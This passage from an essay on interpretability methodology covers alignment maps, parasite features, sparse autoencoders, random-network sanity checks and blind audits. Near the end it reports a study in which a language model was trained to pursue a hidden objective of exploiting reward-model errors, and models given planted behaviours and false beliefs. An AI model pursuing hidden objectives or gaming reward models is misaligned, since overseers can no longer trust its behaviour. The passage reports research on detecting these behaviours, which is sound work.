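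If the bracket network met the assumptions, one map of this kind would give Ruth's lookup tables 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy, and another would do the same for Paul's counter. Each explanation is short only if we leave out its map, which may be far longer than the algorithm. We could include the map's length, but we would then need a code for maps.

### Perfect scores in untrained models

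A theorem about unlimited maps doesn't show that researchers would find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the name task that Chen and colleagues used with GPT-2. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and small reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps.

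With these maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights, whatever their size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because the untrained models could not do the task. The alignment also worked, though less well, for the two smallest models after training, which never learned the task either.

During training, the 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers gave nearly perfect scores from the beginning, while maps with one or two layers gave perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Training apparently arranges the information so that a simpler map can use it.

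The maps' accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in their training data, so the maps had learned less than their scores suggested. A real variable for the order of the names should work with any names, so this failure is a good reason to reject the maps without having to measure their complexity. Geiger and colleagues also recommend connecting claims about computation to generalisation and prediction.

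The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but a smaller experiment shows that researchers may not find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to compare two pairs of inputs and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. Linear maps located the comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. When the researchers tested for a different algorithm, which copies the first input and works out the answer in one step, every kind of map scored about 50 per cent. They think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, since the information was present.

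### What supports linearity

The rising scores of linear maps suggest that linearity is related to training in some way. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see the scores as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but say they can't formalize this intuition. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps too may have partly learned the task.

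A better argument for expecting linear features is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so a later neuron can directly use a property that lies along a direction. A property that needs a non-linear probe takes extra computation to use. Nanda and colleagues add that a transformer sums the outputs of its components, so researchers can divide any linear reading of the total into contributions from each component. This makes linear features easier to study, but not more likely to exist.

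Linearity also depends less on language than description length does. Ruth's *x* and *y* and Paul's *u* and *v* allow exactly the same linear probes, because each pair consists of weighted sums of the other. The choice of labels still matters, as Othello shows, but this turned out to be useful. When the colour probe failed, someone who trusted linearity had a reason to look for better labels. Those labels could have failed too, so trying them tested the belief in linearity.

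The hypothesis isn't true of every property. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged on a circle in language models, numbers on a helix, and non-linear encodings of grammatical structure and of sequences in recurrent networks. How much these findings count against linearity depends on the definition. A linear probe can pick out each day on a circle, because each day's point lies further in its own direction than the other days' points do, but no single direction puts the days in order. Olah and Jermyn define linearity by whether features add and scale properly, and they allow a feature to have several dimensions, so a circle might not be an exception under their definition.

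Researchers who accept only linear encodings will miss real nonlinear ones, but if they accept every encoding, the theorem applies. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case and using linear maps when there is reason to think the features of interest are linear. The preference for linearity is then a prior belief about particular features and needs evidence about them.

### Linear maps that find false features

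Even linear maps can align a network with an algorithm it doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

Suppose this neuron's activation *x* is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that *y* is a direction that makes the next verb plural when it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so *y* is −1 for each. With the same mixtures as before, *u* and *v* are −4 and −2 for "man", and 2 and 4 for "woman". If a researcher copies *u* from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, *u* and *v* become 2 and −2, which correspond to *x* = 0 and *y* = 2, so the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes it look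 as if gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model contains no such connection.

*Parasite Features* calls such false features "parasite features". They need one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. The paper proves that if the inputs are separated clearly enough, some invertible linear map will join the two directions, even if they are unrelated. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

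The researchers found the false link between gender and verbs in a real Pythia model, without adding a neuron. They also examined a more plausible feature, a variable for the carry in addition, in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model has a variable for this carry, copying its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

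Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably. A slightly more flexible linear map, which could also stretch and skew two dimensions after the rotation, was much more successful. But removing those two dimensions from the model only lowered its accuracy on addition to 98.8 per cent, compared with about 99.1 per cent after removing two random dimensions. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses the two dimensions found by the map.

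The geometry also suggested that the feature was false. In both cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. The two directions could line up when the same kind of map was used to study real agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs. This comparison is useful because the maps are equally flexible, so their simplicity can't explain the difference.

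*Parasite Features* notes that the model may still have a carry variable that it encodes non-linearly. The paper encourages researchers to use more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided they check for spurious pathways. Paul would need to check a linear map for them too. If copying activations along some direction changed the network's answers as his count predicts, he should also remove that direction and see whether the network can still balance brackets.

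## Sparse autoencoders and the choice between counting features and counting bits

Paul could look for a count because he already suspected one. Probes and alignment maps find only properties that somebody has named in advance, and nobody could name all the properties a language model uses. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to get a list of candidate properties without having to name them first. The training applies a simplicity standard, because it rewards dictionaries that describe each input with few features.

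### What the training rewards

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of coefficients *f*, one for each feature in the dictionary, and most of them are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat x$. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise

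$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser description. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that doubling the length of every direction and halving every coefficient would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1. TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping the *k* largest coefficients for each input and setting the rest to zero. Researchers still have to choose λ in the first method and *k* in the second.

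Researchers want features that people can understand, but human ratings are too slow to guide training. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, describe sparsity as a stand-in for those ratings. If 50 features are active on an input, a reader has 50 things to look up, so counting active features is a way to measure parsimony for each input. The count is a fair measure of the reader's work only if each feature makes sense by itself, a condition they call independent additivity. Without it, someone studying a dictionary of 16,384 features might have to understand 134 million pairs.

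### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, some features split into narrower ones. In a 2023 example that Leask and colleagues cite, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, which responded to letters, to digits and to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

Some of these splits reveal a real distinction, but the preference for sparsity can also produce splits that don't. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that colour and shape vary separately.

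### Scoring a dictionary in bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing between dictionaries by description length instead. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each input, the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. If *k* features are active out of *D*, and each coefficient takes *B* bits, the message takes at most about

$$k\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

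bits. A bigger dictionary makes each feature more expensive to name, which counts against splitting.

The paper illustrates the formula with GPT-2. A published autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word) at 7 bits per coefficient. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens is the other extreme, with only one feature ever active. The paper gives the length for this dictionary as 13,993 bits, but that figure comes from multiplying *B* by log₂ *D*. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, but the comparison favours it because it reconstructs only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

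Their analysis of splitting uses two properties, A and B, each present in 10 per cent of inputs. One dictionary has a feature for each. The split dictionary has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. On average, reporting whether a feature with probability *p* is active takes

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which leads to these totals per input:

| Inputs with both properties | Active features, unsplit | Active features, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
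|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (A and B usually together) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Counting active features favours splitting in both rows, while counting bits favours it only when A and B usually occur together, which is when a combined feature seems sensible.

However, the result depends on coding each feature separately. Both dictionaries carry the same information, so a code for all the features at once would need the same number of bits for either, 0.938 in the top row and 0.680 in the bottom one. Ayonrinde and colleagues code features separately on the grounds that people need to understand them separately. The case against splitting here therefore depends on a belief about human readers as well as on compression.

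They tested the proposal on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by comparing autoencoders of different widths that had the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest autoencoder had features that looked like whole digits copied from the data, while the narrowest had features that looked like dots and small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest descriptions had features that looked like pen strokes, which could be reused in several digits.

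The strokes are encouraging because the formula contains no information about how people write digits. But Ayonrinde and colleagues judged by eye that strokes were the most meaningful features, and we already know how people write digits. Nobody has similar independent knowledge about the activations of a language model.

### Two dictionaries with the same error

Counting features and counting bits can disagree even when two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose Dictionary 1 has 16,384 features and uses 50 of them on each input, while Dictionary 2 has 1,048,576 and uses 40. The order of the active features doesn't matter, so naming them means picking out one of the possible sets of *k* features. Leaving out the cost of the dictionary itself, the length per input is

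$$\log_2\binom{D}{k}+kB$$

| | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 50 | 40 |
| Bits to name them | 486 | 641 |
| Total at 8 bits per coefficient | 886 | 961 |
| Total at 32 bits per coefficient | 2,086 | 1,921 |

Counting active features always favours Dictionary 2. Counting bits favours Dictionary 1 at 8 bits per coefficient and Dictionary 2 at 32. Dictionary 2 needs 155 more bits for the names but has ten fewer coefficients to send, so the totals are equal when each coefficient takes 15.5 bits.

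The break-even point also depends on how we name features. The formula that Ayonrinde and colleagues use for their GPT-2 comparison names features one at a time, at 14 bits each for Dictionary 1 and 20 for Dictionary 2, which moves the break-even point to 10 bits per coefficient. At 12 bits, Dictionary 2 then gives the shorter description, even though Dictionary 1 gives the shorter one when we name the whole set at once. Naming the set at once is the better code, because a list uses extra bits to encode an unnecessary order. A code that gave common features shorter names could move the break-even point again.

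Leaving the dictionary out of the bit count favours large dictionaries. At 32 bits per coefficient, even the GPT-2 dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence would need only 2,031 bits, compared with about 3,030 for the ordinary autoencoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues reason that a dictionary is sent only once, so with enough data its size becomes negligible. For a network with 768 activations per token, Dictionary 2 would take about 25 billion more bits to send than Dictionary 1 if the entries were also stored at 32 bits. It saves 165 bits per token at that precision, so it would make up the difference after about 154 million tokens. Researchers commonly train autoencoders on more text than that, but nobody would read nearly that much to understand one.

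### What could fix the precision

The choice between the two dictionaries now depends on how precisely we need to know each coefficient. We could take the precision from the number format in which the network runs. A 16-bit format would favor Dictionary 2 by about five bits. But engineers choose formats for speed and memory, and a network that stores numbers in 16 bits may not use all 16.

Ayonrinde and colleagues have a better method. They set a maximum error, then round the coefficients more and more coarsely until the error exceeds it. On the digits, about 5 bits per coefficient were enough. The rounding changed the error by only about 0.0001, and the maximum was 0.0150. They also let researchers define the error as how much worse the network's own predictions become, which ties the precision to differences that affect the network's output.

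This replaces a choice of precision with a choice of tolerance, which someone still has to make. Gauderis and colleagues state that the user specifies how faithful an explanation must be. An auditor looking for rare failures might reasonably demand a smaller error than someone who wants a rough picture.

Still, the choice of tolerance may not matter in a particular case. Each extra bit halves the rounding step, so going from 8 bits to the break-even point of 15.5 makes the steps about 180 times finer. If every defensible tolerance led to between 5 and 10 bits, everyone who named the active features as a set would choose Dictionary 1. Researchers can check this by reporting the break-even precision along with the winner. If the break-even point were 7 bits instead, the comparison would mostly reflect the tolerance.

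### Concepts that an autoencoder cannot find

Both standards rank only the dictionaries that training produces, so they face van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot, in which the best available candidate may still be a poor one. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues show in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that the encoder's design limits which concepts a dictionary can contain.

In the original design, which uses ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, has the same limitation. TopK keeps only the k most active features, so the region where a feature is active can have a more complicated shape, but features still separate concepts by angle. Using the same k for every input also amounts to assuming that every concept has the same number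 of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every point in a cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate.

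In another experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK autoencoders explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than its number of dimensions. The other designs used more features for the more complicated clusters. A researcher who insisted on 50 active features for every input would thus be assuming that no concept needs many more than 50.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an autoencoder, SpaDE, that measures distances from learned points instead of using flat boundaries. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster and had the most specific features on activations from an image model. They designed it for the two difficulties in their tests, so its success there is not surprising. They acknowledge that SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and don't claim it is the best design in general.

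*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds that what it means to recover a concept depends on whether researchers treat concepts as directions or as points. If a model arranges the days of the week on a circle, a dictionary of directions might cover the circle with two features, while a dictionary of points might use seven. The two numbers can't be compared until someone decides what counts as one concept.

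### Whether the features are the right units

Counting dictionary entries would be easier to justify if the entries were the network's basic units. Leask and colleagues looked for evidence that they are not. They inserted features from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries, one at a time, into a dictionary with 768. Features with no close match in the small dictionary, such as one for the phrase "make sure", usually improved the reconstruction. The small dictionary had therefore missed some information and described other information more coarsely.

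They then trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to see whether the features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

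The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions. The method is also designed to find sparse combinations, so it might find some whether or not the network uses them. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that one Einstein feature is obviously a single thing. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task, and they are unsure whether basic units exist. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to test.

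### What recurs across training runs

Researchers can also check which features depend on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

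| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Among the TopK autoencoders, having fewer features active at a time made the dictionary more reproducible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small Pythia model, using a looser test that required a feature to reappear in only two other runs. About 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active at a time and 56 per cent with 128, but only 3 per cent with 256. This result supports sparsity without relying on anyone's sense of what is simple.

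Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features matter little individually, and that many respond to fragments of words or punctuation. But they were not simply noise, because the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same low-dimensional region of activation space. The runs probably used different axes for the same region, as Ruth and Paul did when one used *x* and *y* and the other used mixtures of them. In an artificial dataset where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, the autoencoders found the plane but rarely the same directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

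Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Collecting features from several runs and keeping the ones that recurred most often produced a more stable dictionary with nearly the same reconstruction quality.

A feature that recurs across runs doesn't depend on the random starting values, but it may still depend on the architecture, because every run uses the same encoder design and therefore the same assumptions about concepts. Recurrence also doesn't determine which architecture to use. In the table, the ReLU autoencoder has the most stable features but the worst reconstruction, so researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for the extra stability.

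### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers have started to divide up a network's weights instead of its activations. The aim of parameter decomposition is to describe the machinery that does the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction in the output. They look for pieces that meet four requirements:

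- The pieces add up to the network's original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Removing any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece contains as little machinery as possible.

The third requirement, their test of faithfulness, is stricter than a test that removes all the unneeded pieces together. If the bracket network contained two sets of neurons that cancelled each other, both would count as needed, because removing only one would change the output. An explanation therefore can't be made simpler by leaving out parts of the network that cancel each other.

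The last requirement rules out treating the whole network as one piece, which would be like Ruth putting all 256 strings in one table. Restricting each piece to one input direction and one output direction was not enough, because such a piece can sometimes combine several unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty for pieces that many inputs need. Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties, so the balance between faithfulness, minimality and simplicity depends on weights the researchers choose. They say they are not confident that their penalties are the best ones.

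They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found 9,972 active pieces, of which about 205 were needed at each position in a text. Using only the needed pieces raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for counting a piece as needed. The original model had reached that level of error after about 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so the selected pieces leave out much of what it learned later.

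The faithfulness test also has limits. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces. The outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps of this search, and by 25 after 160 steps. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable, which leaves open how much resistance an explanation should have.

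Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation of a layer. One transcoder feature may write to several layers, and one piece has more parameters than some transcoder features, so they counted the active parts in three ways. Their method gave better predictions for a given number of parts whichever way they counted. The advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objective, though their method was less sensitive to changing the objective between training and testing.

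Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen dataset. The number of mechanisms a researcher finds therefore depends partly on which data they choose.

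## Tests that separate network structure from the investigator's expectations

The number of features or mechanisms that researchers find in a network depends partly on their choices. To see how much, they can apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing, or to one whose algorithm they already know. They can also withhold the expected answer from the people investigating the network.

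### Saliency maps of random networks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that matter most to a network's answer, such as the pixels that lead it to label a photograph "dog". In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for these maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the test and applies it to several methods. The researcher takes a trained network and replaces its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. After each layer, the researcher remakes the maps and measures how closely they resemble the originals. Maps that reflect what the network learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

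According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, saliency maps could still look plausible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. A map that only traced the outlines in a photograph would look sensible for any network, because the outlines come from the photograph. Someone who expected the network to recognise dogs by their heads would see a head in the map and take it as confirmation.

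The check also involves choices about what to randomise. Even in what *Playing the network backward* calls full randomisation, the networks keep their trained normalisation layers, and one also keeps part of its trained attention layers.

Some methods pass, including one that *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied to a network similar to the weather forecaster GraphCast and to five versions of it with random weights. The random versions' explanations always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's. The trained network's explanations also had almost no spatial similarity to the input, so they weren't just reproducing it. This shows that the explanations depend on the learned weights, but they could still be wrong, since a map that added up the weights in some arbitrary way would probably pass too.

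### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with several altered versions:

- Two versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the numbers with which a model represents each token.
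- One version was the model as it stood before its first training step.
- A control version kept the trained weights but received fresh random numbers for every token, so that its activations carried no information about the text.

They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for every feature. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

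In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions also resembled the trained model more than the control on standard reconstruction measures. Every autoencoder in the main experiments used 32 features per token, so these measures compare accuracy at a fixed sparsity. A sparse and accurate description of the activations is therefore not evidence that training created the structure it describes.

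The features found in the random networks were real. A network with random weights still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activation, and a feature labelled "Tuesday" may describe that pattern correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is sparse, since most concepts appear rarely, and that random layers preserve or increase this sparsity. *Position* (2026) therefore treats distinguishing a network's computation from the structure of its data as an open problem.

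Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The labels' scores also differed more between trained and random models when the models were smallest. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, so the failure to distinguish the two isn't universal.

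The failure shows that a method can produce convincing explanations without learned structure, but not that anyone's beliefs produced them. A language model wrote and scored these labels, and regularities in ordinary text may be enough to explain the high scores. A researcher's expectations matter later, when the researcher concludes from a good score that the network has learned the concept in the label.

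Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the check with a GPT-2 model whose weights were random. The automated labels could again score highly, but the share of features that recurred when the autoencoder was retrained from different starting values fell sharply, leaving most features unstable. Recurrence across runs is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a high label score, which a random network can also produce.

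### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a milder version, the feature directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

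Korznikov and colleagues report that these restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones on the accuracy of labels (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that current measures aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

However, many of the closest matches came from the milder version, which can learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value is 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times any new direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so being able to reach 0.6 with almost any target gives the milder version a lot of freedom.

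The fully random versions did worse than ordinary autoencoders on some measures. With one type of autoencoder, fixed random directions explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent after ordinary training. With another type, they scored about 0.6 on editing facts, compared with about 0.73 for the ordinary ones. But they matched the ordinary autoencoder's score of 0.70 on predicting a concept from a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Anyone who searches that many features for an expected concept will probably find a candidate.

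### A significance test for explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found places in the scan that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

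The paper proposes a formal test to prevent similar mistakes in interpretability. Its null hypothesis is that the explanation fits only as well as the same method's explanations of random computation. The alternative is that it fits better. The researcher first chooses a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy or how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. They then create *B* random networks with the same architecture, apply the whole method to each, and calculate

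$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with }T\ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the real network. If none of 20 random networks reaches that score, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, *p* is 2/21, or 0.095. With 20 random networks, a result therefore has to beat all of them to count as significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Running many tests can produce false positives here, as it did with the salmon. Someone who ran this test separately on 12 layers would have a 44 per cent chance of at least one false positive if the layers were independent. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by 12, and *p* can't be that small with fewer than 239 random networks.

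The paper illustrates the test with three probing experiments, each comparing a trained network with 20 random ones. In the first, linear probes predicted from BERT's activations whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Although the random networks kept the trained embeddings, probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better.

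Activations in a random network still reflect which words are in a review, and words like "awful" are strong clues to the reviewer's opinion. The probe's success was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned anything further, though the first result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

Researchers must also decide what a network without the claimed structure would look like. Besides random weights, the paper suggests applying a random rotation to the activations or shuffling the labels. A rotation mixes neurons together, so it is useful for testing claims about individual neurons but not for testing a linear probe, which does equally well on the rotated activations. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe does better than chance, but the probes on random versions of BERT could also beat chance.

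None of these controls would help Ruth and Paul decide between their explanations, because a random network can't balance brackets and both explanations would easily beat that baseline. They would need to know how well Ruth's method scores on a network that actually works by counting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its own correction a very low bar and recommends testing findings against meaningful alternative computations.

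### Networks with a known algorithm

Ruth and Paul could build such networks with Tracr, a compiler released in 2023 that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Ruth could compile her lookup tables and Paul could compile his counter. Each could then check whether their method correctly identifies which of the two a network uses.

Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method might succeed on them and fail on ordinary networks. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks, is meant to be more realistic. It trains each network to follow a specified circuit by swapping activations between inputs and penalising outputs that differ from the circuit's predictions. It also penalises effects from parts of the network outside the circuit. Researchers can then score a circuit-finding method by how much of the specified circuit it recovers.

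If a method fails on a network like this, it has missed structure that is certainly there. A success is weaker evidence, because the designers can only build in algorithms that somebody has thought of, and they may arrange them the way current methods assume. For example, if the designers expect every variable to have its own direction and the method looks for directions, the test can't check that shared assumption.

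Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, combining about 20 directions to make each data point. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. The data therefore matched the theory behind autoencoders unusually well.

When every direction was equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. These failures are hard to dismiss because the designers had made the problem easy. TopK's near-perfect result is less informative about real networks,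 because nobody knows whether their activations are built this way. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK features recurred less often than those of JumpReLU, which failed here.

There is also direct evidence that how designers build in an answer affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models, each to have one of three odd behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the behaviours with four interpretability methods.

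The methods' success varied widely with the training method, the behaviour, the model architecture and how the training data was produced. The behaviour was often harder to find when the researchers built it into an ordinary stage of training than when they added it afterwards, as is usual. It was generally much harder to find in models that learned it by training on another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that results on current test models are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on behaviour that develops naturally.

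### Blind investigations

In a blind investigation, the people who examine a network don't know what its designers put there. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models even where it had learned that those scores were mistaken. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

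The teams didn't know the objective, so they couldn't steer their analysis towards it or choose a label to match it. Their success is better evidence than an explanation from someone who already knew the objective. People who label neurons usually have no known answer to check their labels against.

The teams still had expectations, since they knew that something was hidden in the model and presumably had views about what hidden objectives are like. They also investigated only one model, so the game can't separate skill from a preconception that happened to be right. If the bracket network does count brackets, an investigator who expects every network to count will be right without looking at it. A blind test can expose this only if the right answer varies between networks.

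Szablewski and colleagues varied the hidden behaviour to be found and used language models as investigators. One model read the output of an interpretability method and guessed the behaviour, and another, which was given the answer, graded the guess. As a check, the investigator also tried to guess from samples of ordinary text that the trained models had written. It almost always failed. The exceptions were some of the submarine models, which the researchers left out of their main results. Later successes must therefore have depended on the interpretability methods.

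Only two of the four methods were blind in this way. For the other two, the researchers measured how strongly the model's activations pointed to words related to the behaviour. Someone has to know the behaviour to choose those words, so the score can show only whether an expected answer is present.

Blinding also does not change the investigator's standards. The teams in the auditing game were looking for a particular fact, and the designers could tell them whether they had found it. But Ruth and Paul disagree about which of two explanations is simpler, and hiding the network's origin would not change what either of them considers simple.

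### One network and two expectations

A psychologist could test whether expectations change judgements of simplicity by varying the expectations. Suppose forty interpretability researchers receive the same bracket network, measurements and descriptions of Ruth's explanation (A) and Paul's (B). Twenty, chosen at random, first read that networks of this size usually memorise, while the other twenty read that such networks usually learn to count. Everyone then says which explanation is simpler.

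None of the studies described so far did this, and perhaps no published experiment has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a brain-imaging study in which research groups reached different results from the same data and question. But nobody had assigned those groups their expectations, so the study can't show whether expectations or methods caused the disagreement.

Suppose that 15 of the 20 researchers who expected memorising choose A, compared with 7 of the 20 who expected counting. If the reading had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2.5 per cent of the time. The estimated effect is 40 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 points.

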